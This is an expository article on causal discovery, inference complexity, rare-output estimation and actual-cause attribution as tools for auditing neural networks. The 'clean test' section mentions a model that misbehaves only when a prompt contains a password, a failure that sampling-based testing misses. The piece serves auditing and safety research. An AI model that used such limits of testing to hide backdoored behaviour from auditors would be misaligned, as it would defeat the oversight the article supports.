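The learner searches for a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Suppose smoking causes cancer and cancer causes a cloudy X-ray. Smokers then have cloudy X-rays more often than non-smokers. But among people with cancer, smokers and non-smokers have cloudy X-rays equally often, so smoking and X-ray results are independent given cancer. The learner can therefore rule out an arrow between smoking and X-ray results.

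The same independence would hold if the arrows ran the other way, from X-ray to cancer to smoking, or if cancer caused both of the others. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) explains that graphs with the same independences form an equivalence class, and independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish between them. The tests do reveal the directions of arrows when two unrelated variables have a common effect. If smoking and some unrelated exposure both cause cancer, the two are independent in the whole population but dependent among cancer patients, since a patient who never smoked is more likely to have had the exposure. Trying every graph is infeasible because the number of possible directed acyclic graphs grows from 25 with three variables to about 784 billion with eight.

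Methods of this kind usually assume that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. Statisticians call this assumption faithfulness, which is unrelated to a circuit's faithfulness to a network. Neural networks can easily violate it. If a unit computes the "exclusive or" of two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, its value is independent of each input alone, even though both inputs cause it. In the twelve-unit network built from a graph, the units a, b, c, d and e always have the same value. Given b, the value of a adds no information about ab, so an independence test would lead the learner to delete the arrow from a to ab. But an auditor who runs the network on input 1 and forces a to zero will see ab switch off.

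Nearly redundant units cause a milder version of the problem, in which a real dependence is too weak to detect in a finite sample. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) measures this with the largest threshold that separates the correlations the graph implies, which must all lie above it, from all other correlations, which must lie below it. When that threshold is close to zero, a learner needs a lot of data to tell a weak arrow from a missing one.

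### Why the smallest Bayesian network is hard to find

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a probability table for each variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its table gives its probabilities for every combination of their values. If the variable has r possible values and its parents have q combinations of values, the table needs (r − 1)q numbers, called parameters, so extra arrows increase the parameter count.

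*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any Bayesian network with at most d parameters can represent a given distribution exactly. This holds even if the learner has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any question about independence, so the problem would remain hard with unlimited data. It also stays NP-hard if no variable may have more than k parents, for any k of 3 or more.

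The proof starts from Feedback Arc Set, the problem of deciding whether removing at most k arrows from a directed graph can break all its cycles. This problem is NP-complete even when each node touches at most three arrows. Chickering and colleagues turn each node into a variable and each arrow into a component with seven observed variables and one hidden variable, H, which affects two of the observed ones, C and F. C and F stay dependent whatever else the learner conditions on, because it cannot observe H, so it has to draw an arrow between them.

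If the arrow runs from C to F, the tables for C and F need 16 parameters, and the component contains a directed path from the start of the original arrow to its end. If it runs from F to C, the tables need 18 parameters and there is no such path. Choosing the 16-parameter option everywhere would give the fewest parameters, but every cycle in the original graph would then reappear in the Bayesian network, which cannot contain cycles. For a cycle of three nodes, that choice would give 654 parameters, but the smallest valid network has 656 because one component has to use the 18-parameter option. In general, the smallest network needs two extra parameters for each arrow in a smallest feedback arc set of the original graph, so a fast learning algorithm could also be used to solve the feedback arc set problem.

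The oracle doesn't help because whoever builds the instance knows the graph that includes H and can use that graph to answer any independence question quickly.

Chickering and colleagues also describe two cases in which learning is efficient. In the first, some graph over the observed variables matches all the dependences and independences in the data, and the learner knows a limit on the number of parents per variable. In the second, the learner knows an order of the variables consistent with the best graph, and the distribution matches some directed acyclic graph, possibly with hidden variables. They doubt that these assumptions hold in most real applications. But a neural network's architecture does supply an order, even if the distribution of its activations may not match any such graph.

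### Why sparse causal models escape the theorem

Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, point out that this hardness comes from allowing only one-way arrows, as a Bayesian network does. A causal model can also use a double-headed edge to show that two variables have a hidden common cause. If the learner joins C and F with such an edge, the pair needs only 12 parameters and the component contains no path that could form a cycle. Every component can then take the same form, and the finished model gives no information about feedback arcs. The hardness theorem only concerns the smallest Bayesian network, although Kitson and colleagues cite it as showing that learning from independence tests is NP-hard.

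A problem can still be hard when one hardness proof doesn't apply to it, so Claassen and colleagues also give an algorithm. It extends the standard PC algorithm, which starts with an edge between every pair of variables. For each pair that is still joined, PC looks for a set of neighbouring variables that makes the two independent, trying small sets first, and deletes the edge if it finds one. It then uses common effects to determine the direction of as many edges as it can. If each of N variables has at most k neighbours in the true graph, there are about N² pairs and N^k sets to try for each, so PC needs on the order of N^(k+2) tests.

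PC can return the wrong graph when there are hidden common causes, because separating two variables may then require conditioning on a variable that neighbours neither of them. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, FCI, searches more widely for such variables, but in the worst case the number of sets it checks grows like 2^N. Claassen and colleagues prove that the separating sets already found for other pairs can be used to find the missing variables. Assuming faithfulness and a perfect oracle, their version, FCI+, recovers everything about the causal graph that can be inferred from the independences, using on the order of N^(2(k+2)) tests.

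A polynomial bound can still be too large to be useful. For N = 1,000 variables with at most k = 3 neighbours each, the bound is about 10¹⁵ tests for PC and about 10³⁰ for FCI+. At a billion tests a second, running that many would take about 12 days for PC and about 30 trillion years for FCI+. Claassen and colleagues accept that the FCI+ bound is infeasible for large N, but they report that the algorithm typically does much better. They expect the largest factor in the bound, N^(2k), to fall to roughly 2^(2k), which in this example is a drop from 10¹⁸ to 64.

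For PC, a single variable with many neighbours is enough to make the bound on the number of tests very large. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, replace the number of neighbours with s, which is often much smaller. In the graph that represents the equivalence class, s is the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by edges whose direction the data leave open. When s is fixed, the number of tests their algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of variables. They also prove that every method based on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 of them. This lower bound counts tests rather than computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

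Suppose each of 50 variables directly affects every later one. Then no two variables are independent, whichever others are conditioned on. A learner who doesn't know the order needs at least 2⁵⁰ − 51 tests, about 10¹⁵, to confirm this, because any untested conditioning set might have made some pair independent. A learner who knows the order needs only one test per pair, or 1,225 in total. Franquesa Monés and colleagues show that it is enough to test whether an earlier variable and a later one are independent given all the others that precede the later one. But the tests for the last variable condition on 48 others, which requires a lot of data unless the learner makes further assumptions about the form of the relationships.

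### How much experiments help

A learner who can intervene can find causal directions by experiment instead of inferring them from patterns of independence. In each experiment, the learner forces a chosen set of variables to random values and observes the others. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many such experiments determine the whole graph when there are no hidden common causes.

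Their best strategy in effect gives each variable a binary label. With 1,024 variables, each label has ten digits. In the first experiment the learner randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of them. If the two stay dependent in that experiment whatever else the learner conditions on, an arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other. If not, the arrow runs the other way or is absent, and the learner can tell which from an eleventh round with no interventions.

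Randomising many variables at once may be impractical, so researchers have also derived bounds for smaller interventions. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) adds a minimum number of experiments that holds even if the learner uses randomness and earlier results to choose each one. The table gives the worst-case numbers, where K is the most variables the learner can randomise in one experiment.

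| What the learner can do | Number of experiments | With 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise any number at once | log₂N + 1 | 11 |
| Randomise at most K at once | (N/K − 1) + (N/2K) log₂K | 191 for K = 16 |
| Randomise at most K at once, choosing at random | at least N/2K | at least 32 for K = 16 |
| Randomise one at a time | N − 1 | 1,023 |

Checking a proposed causal graph takes fewer experiments than discovering one. According to *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022), the learner only has to test "covered" edges, those whose two ends have the same other parents. With single-variable experiments, the learner needs to experiment on the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered edge whose direction is still unknown. Finding such a set is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-complete in general, but covered edges never form a loop,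 so a standard algorithm can find it quickly. If each of 1,000 variables affects every later one, checking the graph takes 500 single-variable experiments, while discovering it can take 999.

Hidden common causes increase the number of experiments a learner needs. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that to find out which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly, every pair of variables needs an experiment that forces the first but not the second, and another that forces the second but not the first. The binary labels still work if the learner uses each digit twice, once to force the variables with a 1 and once to force those with a 0, which makes 20 experiments for 1,024 variables. Recovering every direct arrow and hidden cause takes more experiments. For some graphs, a learner who has to plan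 them all in advance needs a number proportional to the number of variables.

These figures count experiments, not the data or computation each one needs. Eberhardt and colleagues assume the learner knows all the true independences in each experiment. For a neural network, one experiment would require many runs with different random values.

Interventions make causal graphs easier to learn mostly by settling the direction of edges, which an auditor can usually read off the architecture. They are more useful to an auditor for detecting hidden common causes and telling redundant units apart, as when forcing a to zero reveals its effect on ab.

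### When an auditor has to learn a graph

If the variables are the network's own units and the auditor has the weights, the causal graph is already known and doesn't have to be learned from data. A separate question is whether a known graph and the available data determine the size of an effect.

Auditors often prefer learned features to neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as words ending in "-self". But the model's weights connect neurons, not features, so the auditor has to work out which earlier features influence which later ones.

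An auditor may also receive logs of activations without the model that produced them. The auditor then cannot intervene on the model and has to rely on whatever inputs the developer recorded.

Even if an auditor has full access to a network, its exact causal graph may be too dense to read. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input, so almost every component can affect almost every later one. An auditor who wants a short explanation has to keep the strongest connections and drop the rest. The resulting sparse graph reflects a choice about how to summarise the network and may not describe its actual structure, unless the network was trained to be sparse.

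In each case the auditor knows the order of the layers, and so doesn't have to search for the directions of the causal links. The hardness proof for Bayesian networks relies on that search. The auditor still has to choose which earlier variables matter for each later one.

### Learning circuits from activations alone

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, present a method called CircuitLasso that works this way. It predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, and keeps an arrow wherever the weight is not zero. The method chooses the weights A to minimise

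‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where X holds the activations of all the components on M inputs. The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by a constant λ, which pushes weak connections to exactly zero. Statisticians call this type of regression the lasso. CircuitLasso fixes every weight from a later component to an earlier one at zero, so the graph cannot contain a cycle.

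The auditor runs the model once on each input to collect the activations. If these come from L locations with d values each, fitting the weights then takes on the order of

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε)

steps, where ε is the permitted distance from the best possible fit. This is polynomial because the order is fixed and because the method looks only for linear relationships. Doubling the number of locations roughly quadruples the cost.

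The main alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching every connection in turn. A more accurate variant, EAP-ig, uses integrated gradients. Yin and colleagues calculate when CircuitLasso needs less computation than EAP-ig, which requires an extra forward and backward pass through the model for each input. For a twelve-block model with 24 locations and standard proportions, their formula favors CircuitLasso when prompts are longer than about 32 tokens (words or parts of words) if ε is 10⁻⁴, or about 320 if ε is 10⁻⁶. They describe the advantage beyond this threshold as guaranteed, but their formulas for the amount of computation each method needs leave out constant factors, so it is better to treat the threshold as a rough guide.

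Transformers are not linear, and a language model's activations have no random noise, since the same prompt always gives the same values. Some causes also lie outside the measured components. Yin and colleagues therefore call CircuitLasso a surrogate that finds the main dependencies, and don't claim that it recovers the true causal graph or the size of any effect. Because the order of the variables is known, CircuitLasso does avoid one failure of similar methods, which can appear to recover the right order on artificial data just by sorting variables by their variance.

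### How accurate the learned graphs are

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. They used sixteen synthetic tasks and one realistic task, in which the model must work out which person a sentence refers to. The error is the number of edges a method misses or wrongly adds. The share of true edges found covers only the synthetic tasks.

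| Method | Average error | Average time | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds | 40% |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds | – |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49 seconds | 49% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 34 seconds | 30% |

CircuitLasso is about three times faster than EAP-ig at similar accuracy, but neither method is very accurate, and nor is EAP. The circuits in the sixteen synthetic tasks have only 3.3 edges on average, so a method that always returned an empty graph would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averages 2.4, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso finds no true edges in four tasks. An auditor could reasonably use it to find candidate connections, but shouldn't treat a missing edge as evidence that two components are unconnected.

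The speed matters more for learned features. Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, using 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. Each pair of consecutive layers has about a billion possible arrows. Each feature has more possible parents than there are sentences, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. CircuitLasso chooses among them using a penalty that favors sparse graphs, so the sparsity of the result is partly an assumption.

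Some of the resulting paths make sense. A last-layer feature for words ending in "-self" traces back through similar features in the four layers before it. But the graph also has an arrow to this feature from one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider the arrow spurious and think it arises because the two ideas often appear in the same sentence. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active only on "himself". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the later word "hungry" cannot have affected that activation. The method discards word order because it averages each feature over the whole sentence before fitting the weights.

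Ablation gives a better test of whether the selected features matter to the model. When Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 itself, CircuitLasso's circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, which chooses features by intervening on them. They also compared the two methods on predicting people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which gender misleadingly predicted profession. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds and SHIFT in 908. After a person identified the gender-related features and the researchers removed them and retrained the classifier, accuracy was 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. This experiment used features from a single layer, so it tested the choice of features but not the arrows between them.

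In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs over features of GPT-2 Medium on three reasoning datasets, then checked them with interventions. The graphs contained 5–6% of the possible edges. They scored 5.65, against 1.03 for a random baseline, on a measure that compares the downstream effects of graph-guided interventions with those of random ones. This supports using such graphs to decide where to intervene, though it doesn't confirm each edge. An auditor can test the important edges one at a time if they can run the model, but not if they have only logs.

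## If every weight is known, how hard is it to calculate how often a behaviour occurs and what caused it?

An auditor who has a network's weights has its complete causal model, but calculating what that model implies can take far more computation than anyone has, just as a person can know every rule of chess without knowing the result of perfect play. Auditors often want to know how often a behaviour occurs over some distribution of inputs and which components caused a particular output. Both are hard to calculate in the worst case.

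### Exact and approximate probabilities

Computer scientists first studied the difficulty of calculating probabilities from a known model using Bayesian networks, where the task is called inference. A neural network with random inputs can be treated as a Bayesian network. In the three-input network built from a formula, for example, the inputs become three independent fair coin flips. Every other unit's probability table contains only zeros and ones, because the values the unit receives determine its output.

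If a network encodes a formula with n variables, the number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ times the probability that the network fires. An algorithm for exact inference could therefore solve #SAT, so exact inference is #P-hard. Counting circuits is also #P-hard.

Whether an approximate answer is easier to get depends on the type of error the auditor can accept. An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the true probability, while one with a relative error of 1% is within 1% of the true probability, even if that probability is one in a billion. The difficulty also depends on whether the auditor conditions on another event, for example by asking how often a unit is active when the model gives a false answer.

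| Question | Exact answer | Small additive error | Small relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an event? | #P-hard | fast, by sampling | NP-hard |
| How likely is it, given another event? | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If the probability isn't conditioned on anything, the auditor can estimate how often a behaviour occurs by running the network on random inputs and counting. About 18,500 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Guaranteeing a relative error is much harder, because a method that could do so could also be used to solve SAT, as is true of approximate counting.

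According to *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013), Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved that even crude approximation can be intractable. For conditional probabilities, guaranteeing any additive error below 1/2 is NP-hard. An error of 1/2 is useless, because always answering 1/2 achieves it.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could always estimate such probabilities with an error of less than 1/2. The auditor uses it to estimate the probability that x₁ is 1, given that the network fires. If x₁ is 0 in every satisfying assignment, the true probability is 0, so the estimate must be below 1/2. If x₁ is 1 in every satisfying assignment, the estimate must be above 1/2. The auditor can therefore round the estimate to 0 or 1 and fix x₁ at that value without ruling out every satisfying assignment, if there are any. Repeating this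 for each remaining variable gives a complete assignment after n estimates, and running the network once shows whether it satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Sampling doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the auditor has to discard every run in which the condition isn't met. If a model gives a certain false answer once in a million runs, collecting 1,000 examples of it takes about a billion runs.

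Exact inference is easier in Bayesian networks with low treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. An algorithm can eliminate the variables one at a time, merging the tables that include each variable into a new table. If the variables are binary and the treewidth is w, the algorithm can choose an order in which no table has more than 2^(w+1) entries, so exact inference is fixed-parameter tractable in the treewidth. This is little help with neural networks, because two consecutive layers of m units each have a treewidth of at least m if every unit in one is connected to every unit in the other. For m = 512, the limit on table size is more than 10¹⁵⁴ entries.

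The other exception covers networks in which no probability in any table is close to zero. If every entry is at least 0.1 and the auditor conditions on the values of two variables, those values occur together in at least one run in 100, so sampling works well. Neural networks fall outside this exception because their tables contain zeros. A given combination of unit values can therefore be extremely rare or impossible.

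### What a clean test establishes

If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who doesn't see the behaviour in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at that confidence takes about 3 million runs without the behaviour. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, because the auditor needs to see the behaviour roughly 100 times.

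A model that passes the 3-million-run test could still fail 1,000 times in a day of a billion queries. The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the detector misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled, and a guarantee for every input requires a proof. If a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain password, and the password never appears in the test distribution, the failure rate on that distribution is zero. The failure rate in deployment depends on how many people know the password.

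### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has looked for ways to estimate these rates without waiting for a failure to appear. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each model would rank a chosen token as the most likely to come next, given random sequences from each of eight distributions. They found the true probabilities by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples from each distribution, then tested their estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

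Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then weights each hit to correct for the search. If the search picks an input 1,000 times as often as the original distribution would, each hit on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. Another approach extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. In one version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the auditor splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand recorded activations yield a million combinations. This gives the right rate if the two parts are independent, but they may not be.

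Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain sampling and that importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

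Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It scores each by how close the target token is to being ranked first, discards those that score below a threshold and copies the rest. It then changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and repeats these steps with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population survives each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

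When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who mainly fears missing a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer QLD, although none of the methods is precise. The spread of the estimates' errors across tokens ranges from a factor of about 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because an event with probability one in a billion is expected only about four times in 2³² runs.

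The experiments are also far from a realistic audit. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, the largest model had four layers, and the behaviour was a single token. An artificial activation may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification that a model is safe.

Other researchers study whole responses. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often repeated sampling from one prompt gives a harmful answer. It steers the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives such answers more often, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. The method needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, but it covers only the chosen prompt.

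### Predicting a rate without running the network

More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to calculate rates from the structure of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* motivates this with the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying the results gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples. The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

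ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all of the hundred that an auditor tries. A sampling estimate of its average output would be 1. If a simple analysis of the weights suggests an average of 0 and reveals nothing else, a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it doesn't treat the hundred runs as evidence about the other inputs. To reach an estimate of 1, a mechanistic method needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

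ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it receives a short explanation of the particular network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It doesn't conflict with the hardness of inference, because the method only has to match sampling's additive error and doesn't have to find the explanation itself. The principle wouldn't by itself solve the problem of rare events, because sampling can't measure a rate of one in a billion with 10,000 runs, and a method that only matched sampling couldn't either. ARC hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

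The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and random, normally distributed inputs. Their method approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running any inputs. For example, if a ReLU unit's total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Units in the same layer are correlated and their total inputs are not exactly normal, so the method also tracks covariances and higher-order corrections.

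Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth, their method can reach a sufficiently small target error faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. In networks with 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, given the same amount of computation. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

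The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Their method's error was under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, 100 times below that threshold. It continued to beat all the alternatives they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the threshold.

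A method designed for random weights doesn't take into account the structure that a network gains from training. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, ARC calculated from the weights that the network should make an error on about one in 13,000 inputs, which was very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's calculation was about as efficient as sampling.

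The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its units compute, such as the largest number so far, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Sampling needs only about 450 random inputs to measure the accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked each region of inputs on which the network is linear, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC has posed an open challenge to match sampling on the 432-parameter network.

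These calculations are much further out of reach for large language models. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations of trained models automatically, before AI makes its researchers obsolete. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record structure as it forms in a network during training, then pass that information to the estimation method, but says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step.

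### Which component caused a particular output?

After a model has done something harmful, an auditor may want to know which components caused that one output. The obvious test is to ablate each component in turn but, as with a and b in the twelve-unit network, this misses components that can stand in for each other. A simpler case is a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

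p = x

q = x

y = 1 if p + q > 0, and 0 otherwise

On input 1, ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both turns it off.

The test also fails if one unit is a backup for the other. Suppose q = ReLU(x − p), so that q becomes active only when p is missing. On input 1, p is active and q is zero. If the auditor ablates p, q switches on and keeps the output at 1. Ablating q changes nothing because it was already zero. Single ablations again show no effect from either unit, even though p alone produced the output.

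Philosophers and computer scientists call the cause of a particular event an actual cause. The most widely used definition comes from Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, which first appeared in 2001. Halpern and Pearl later revised it, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified it. In the simplified version, a set of units is an actual cause of an output if three conditions hold:

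1. The units had their stated values and the output occurred.
2. Changing those values would have changed the output, possibly while holding some other units at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Under the second condition, p is a cause despite the backup, because the output turns off if the auditor ablates p and patches q with 0, its value in the original run. In the network with two identical units, p and q together are a cause but neither is one alone. The earlier versions of the definition also let the auditor hold other units, within limits, at values they didn't have in the original run. Holding q at 0 in this network makes the output depend on p, so under those versions p is a cause by itself, and so is q.

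Deciding whether a unit caused an output is hard because the auditor must choose which other units to hold fixed. A reduction from SAT shows that no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP. In the reduction, a unit X has an actual value of 0 and is copied by one other unit for each variable in a formula. The output is 1 if X is 1 and the copies satisfy the formula, and 0 otherwise, so its actual value is 0. When the auditor sets X to 1, every copy becomes 1 except those held at 0. Choosing which copies to hold is therefore the same as choosing an assignment, and X is a cause of the output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

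For example, if the formula is "exactly one of a and b", setting X to 1 makes both copies 1 and leaves the output at 0. If b is also held at 0, the output becomes 1, so X is a cause. An auditor can check any proposed choice of units to hold with one run, so under the simplified definition the problem is NP-complete for a single unit with two possible values. When the proposed cause contains several units, the auditor must also show that no smaller subset of them would be enough, which requires ruling out every choice of units to hold.

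The problem can be even harder under the earlier versions of the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that, under the original definition, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has two values and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general. They prove that under the revised definition, the problem is D₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class combine a Σ₂ᵖ question with a Π₂ᵖ question, and the answer is "yes" only if both answers are "yes".

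A SAT solver may still be fast on the instances that arise in practice. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) shows how to translate the check into a SAT problem for models with no cycles and only two-valued variables. Most neural networks have no cycles, but their activations can take many values. An auditor would first have to reduce each activation to "on" or "off", and the answer could depend on the threshold they chose.

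A simpler option is to ablate small groups of units. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so an auditor can test every pair and perhaps every triple. These tests would find the two identical units, but they would miss a group of four units that can each produce the behaviour alone. They would also miss the backup's role unless the auditor held some units at their original values while ablating others.

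## When does the auditor's access settle the causal answer?

If an auditor has the weights, they determine the answer to every causal question about the network's own units, even when finding it would take too much computation. With less access, the auditor may also have evidence that fits several networks for which the answers differ. Faster computers and better algorithms can't determine which answer is correct without more evidence.

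*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) defines a quantity as identifiable if all models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same available evidence also give the same value for that quantity. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give different values for it.

Shpitser and Pearl also divide questions into three levels, using aspirin as an example. A question about observation is whether people who took an aspirin tend to have headaches. A question about intervention is whether taking one now would prevent a headache. A counterfactual question is whether someone who took an aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it. Counterfactual questions about people are the hardest to answer, because nobody can go back and skip the aspirin. But an auditor who can intervene on a network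 can rerun the same input with one internal value changed, using the same random numbers if the model samples its output.

### What each kind of access settles

The table covers auditors who have only the access listed. Those who can see outputs or intervene on the model can choose their own prompts, while those with activation logs can use only what the developer recorded.

| Access | Does changing the prompt change the output? | Does forcing an internal value change the output? | Does any input trigger the behaviour? | Did certain training examples cause the behaviour? |
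|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | settled for tested prompts | not settled | settled only if a test finds one | not settled |
| Activation logs | needs assumptions | needs assumptions | settled only if the logs contain one | not settled |
| Interventions | settled for tested prompts | settled for tested prompts | settled only if a test finds one | not settled |
| Weights | settled | settled | settled, but may be infeasible to compute | not settled |
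| Training data | not settled | not settled | not settled | needs assumptions or retraining |

An auditor can't tell how a network works inside from its outputs alone, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. For example, in the two small networks with units p and q, the output always equals the input, whether q copies the input or only acts as a backup for p, so the auditor has to look inside to tell the two networks apart.

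An auditor can't tell from the weights alone which training examples caused a behaviour, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. An auditor who also has the data and the training code can retrain the model without the suspect examples, but for a large model this may take about as much compute as the original training.

### A feature that predicts refusals without causing them

Activation logs are the most likely to mislead an auditor. Suppose a developer gives an auditor logs from 1,000 prompts, 200 of them about dangerous chemistry. For each prompt, the logs record whether a certain internal feature was active and whether the model refused to answer.

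| Topic | Refusals with feature active | Refusals with feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemistry | 144 of 180 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Other | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
| All prompts | 146 of 220 (66%) | 54 of 780 (7%) |

Within each topic, the feature makes no difference to how often the model refuses. But an auditor who sees only the bottom row will find that the model refuses nearly ten times as often when the feature is active, which makes the feature look like a refusal mechanism. Dangerous chemistry makes both the feature and refusals more likely, so the topic is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other.

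An intervention exposes this. Suppose the auditor runs the 1,000 prompts again with the feature forced to zero, and once more with it forced on. If the feature has no effect, the model refuses 200 prompts both times, as it did originally. (A backup elsewhere in the network could hide a real effect, so the auditor should also try ablating features that carry similar information.)

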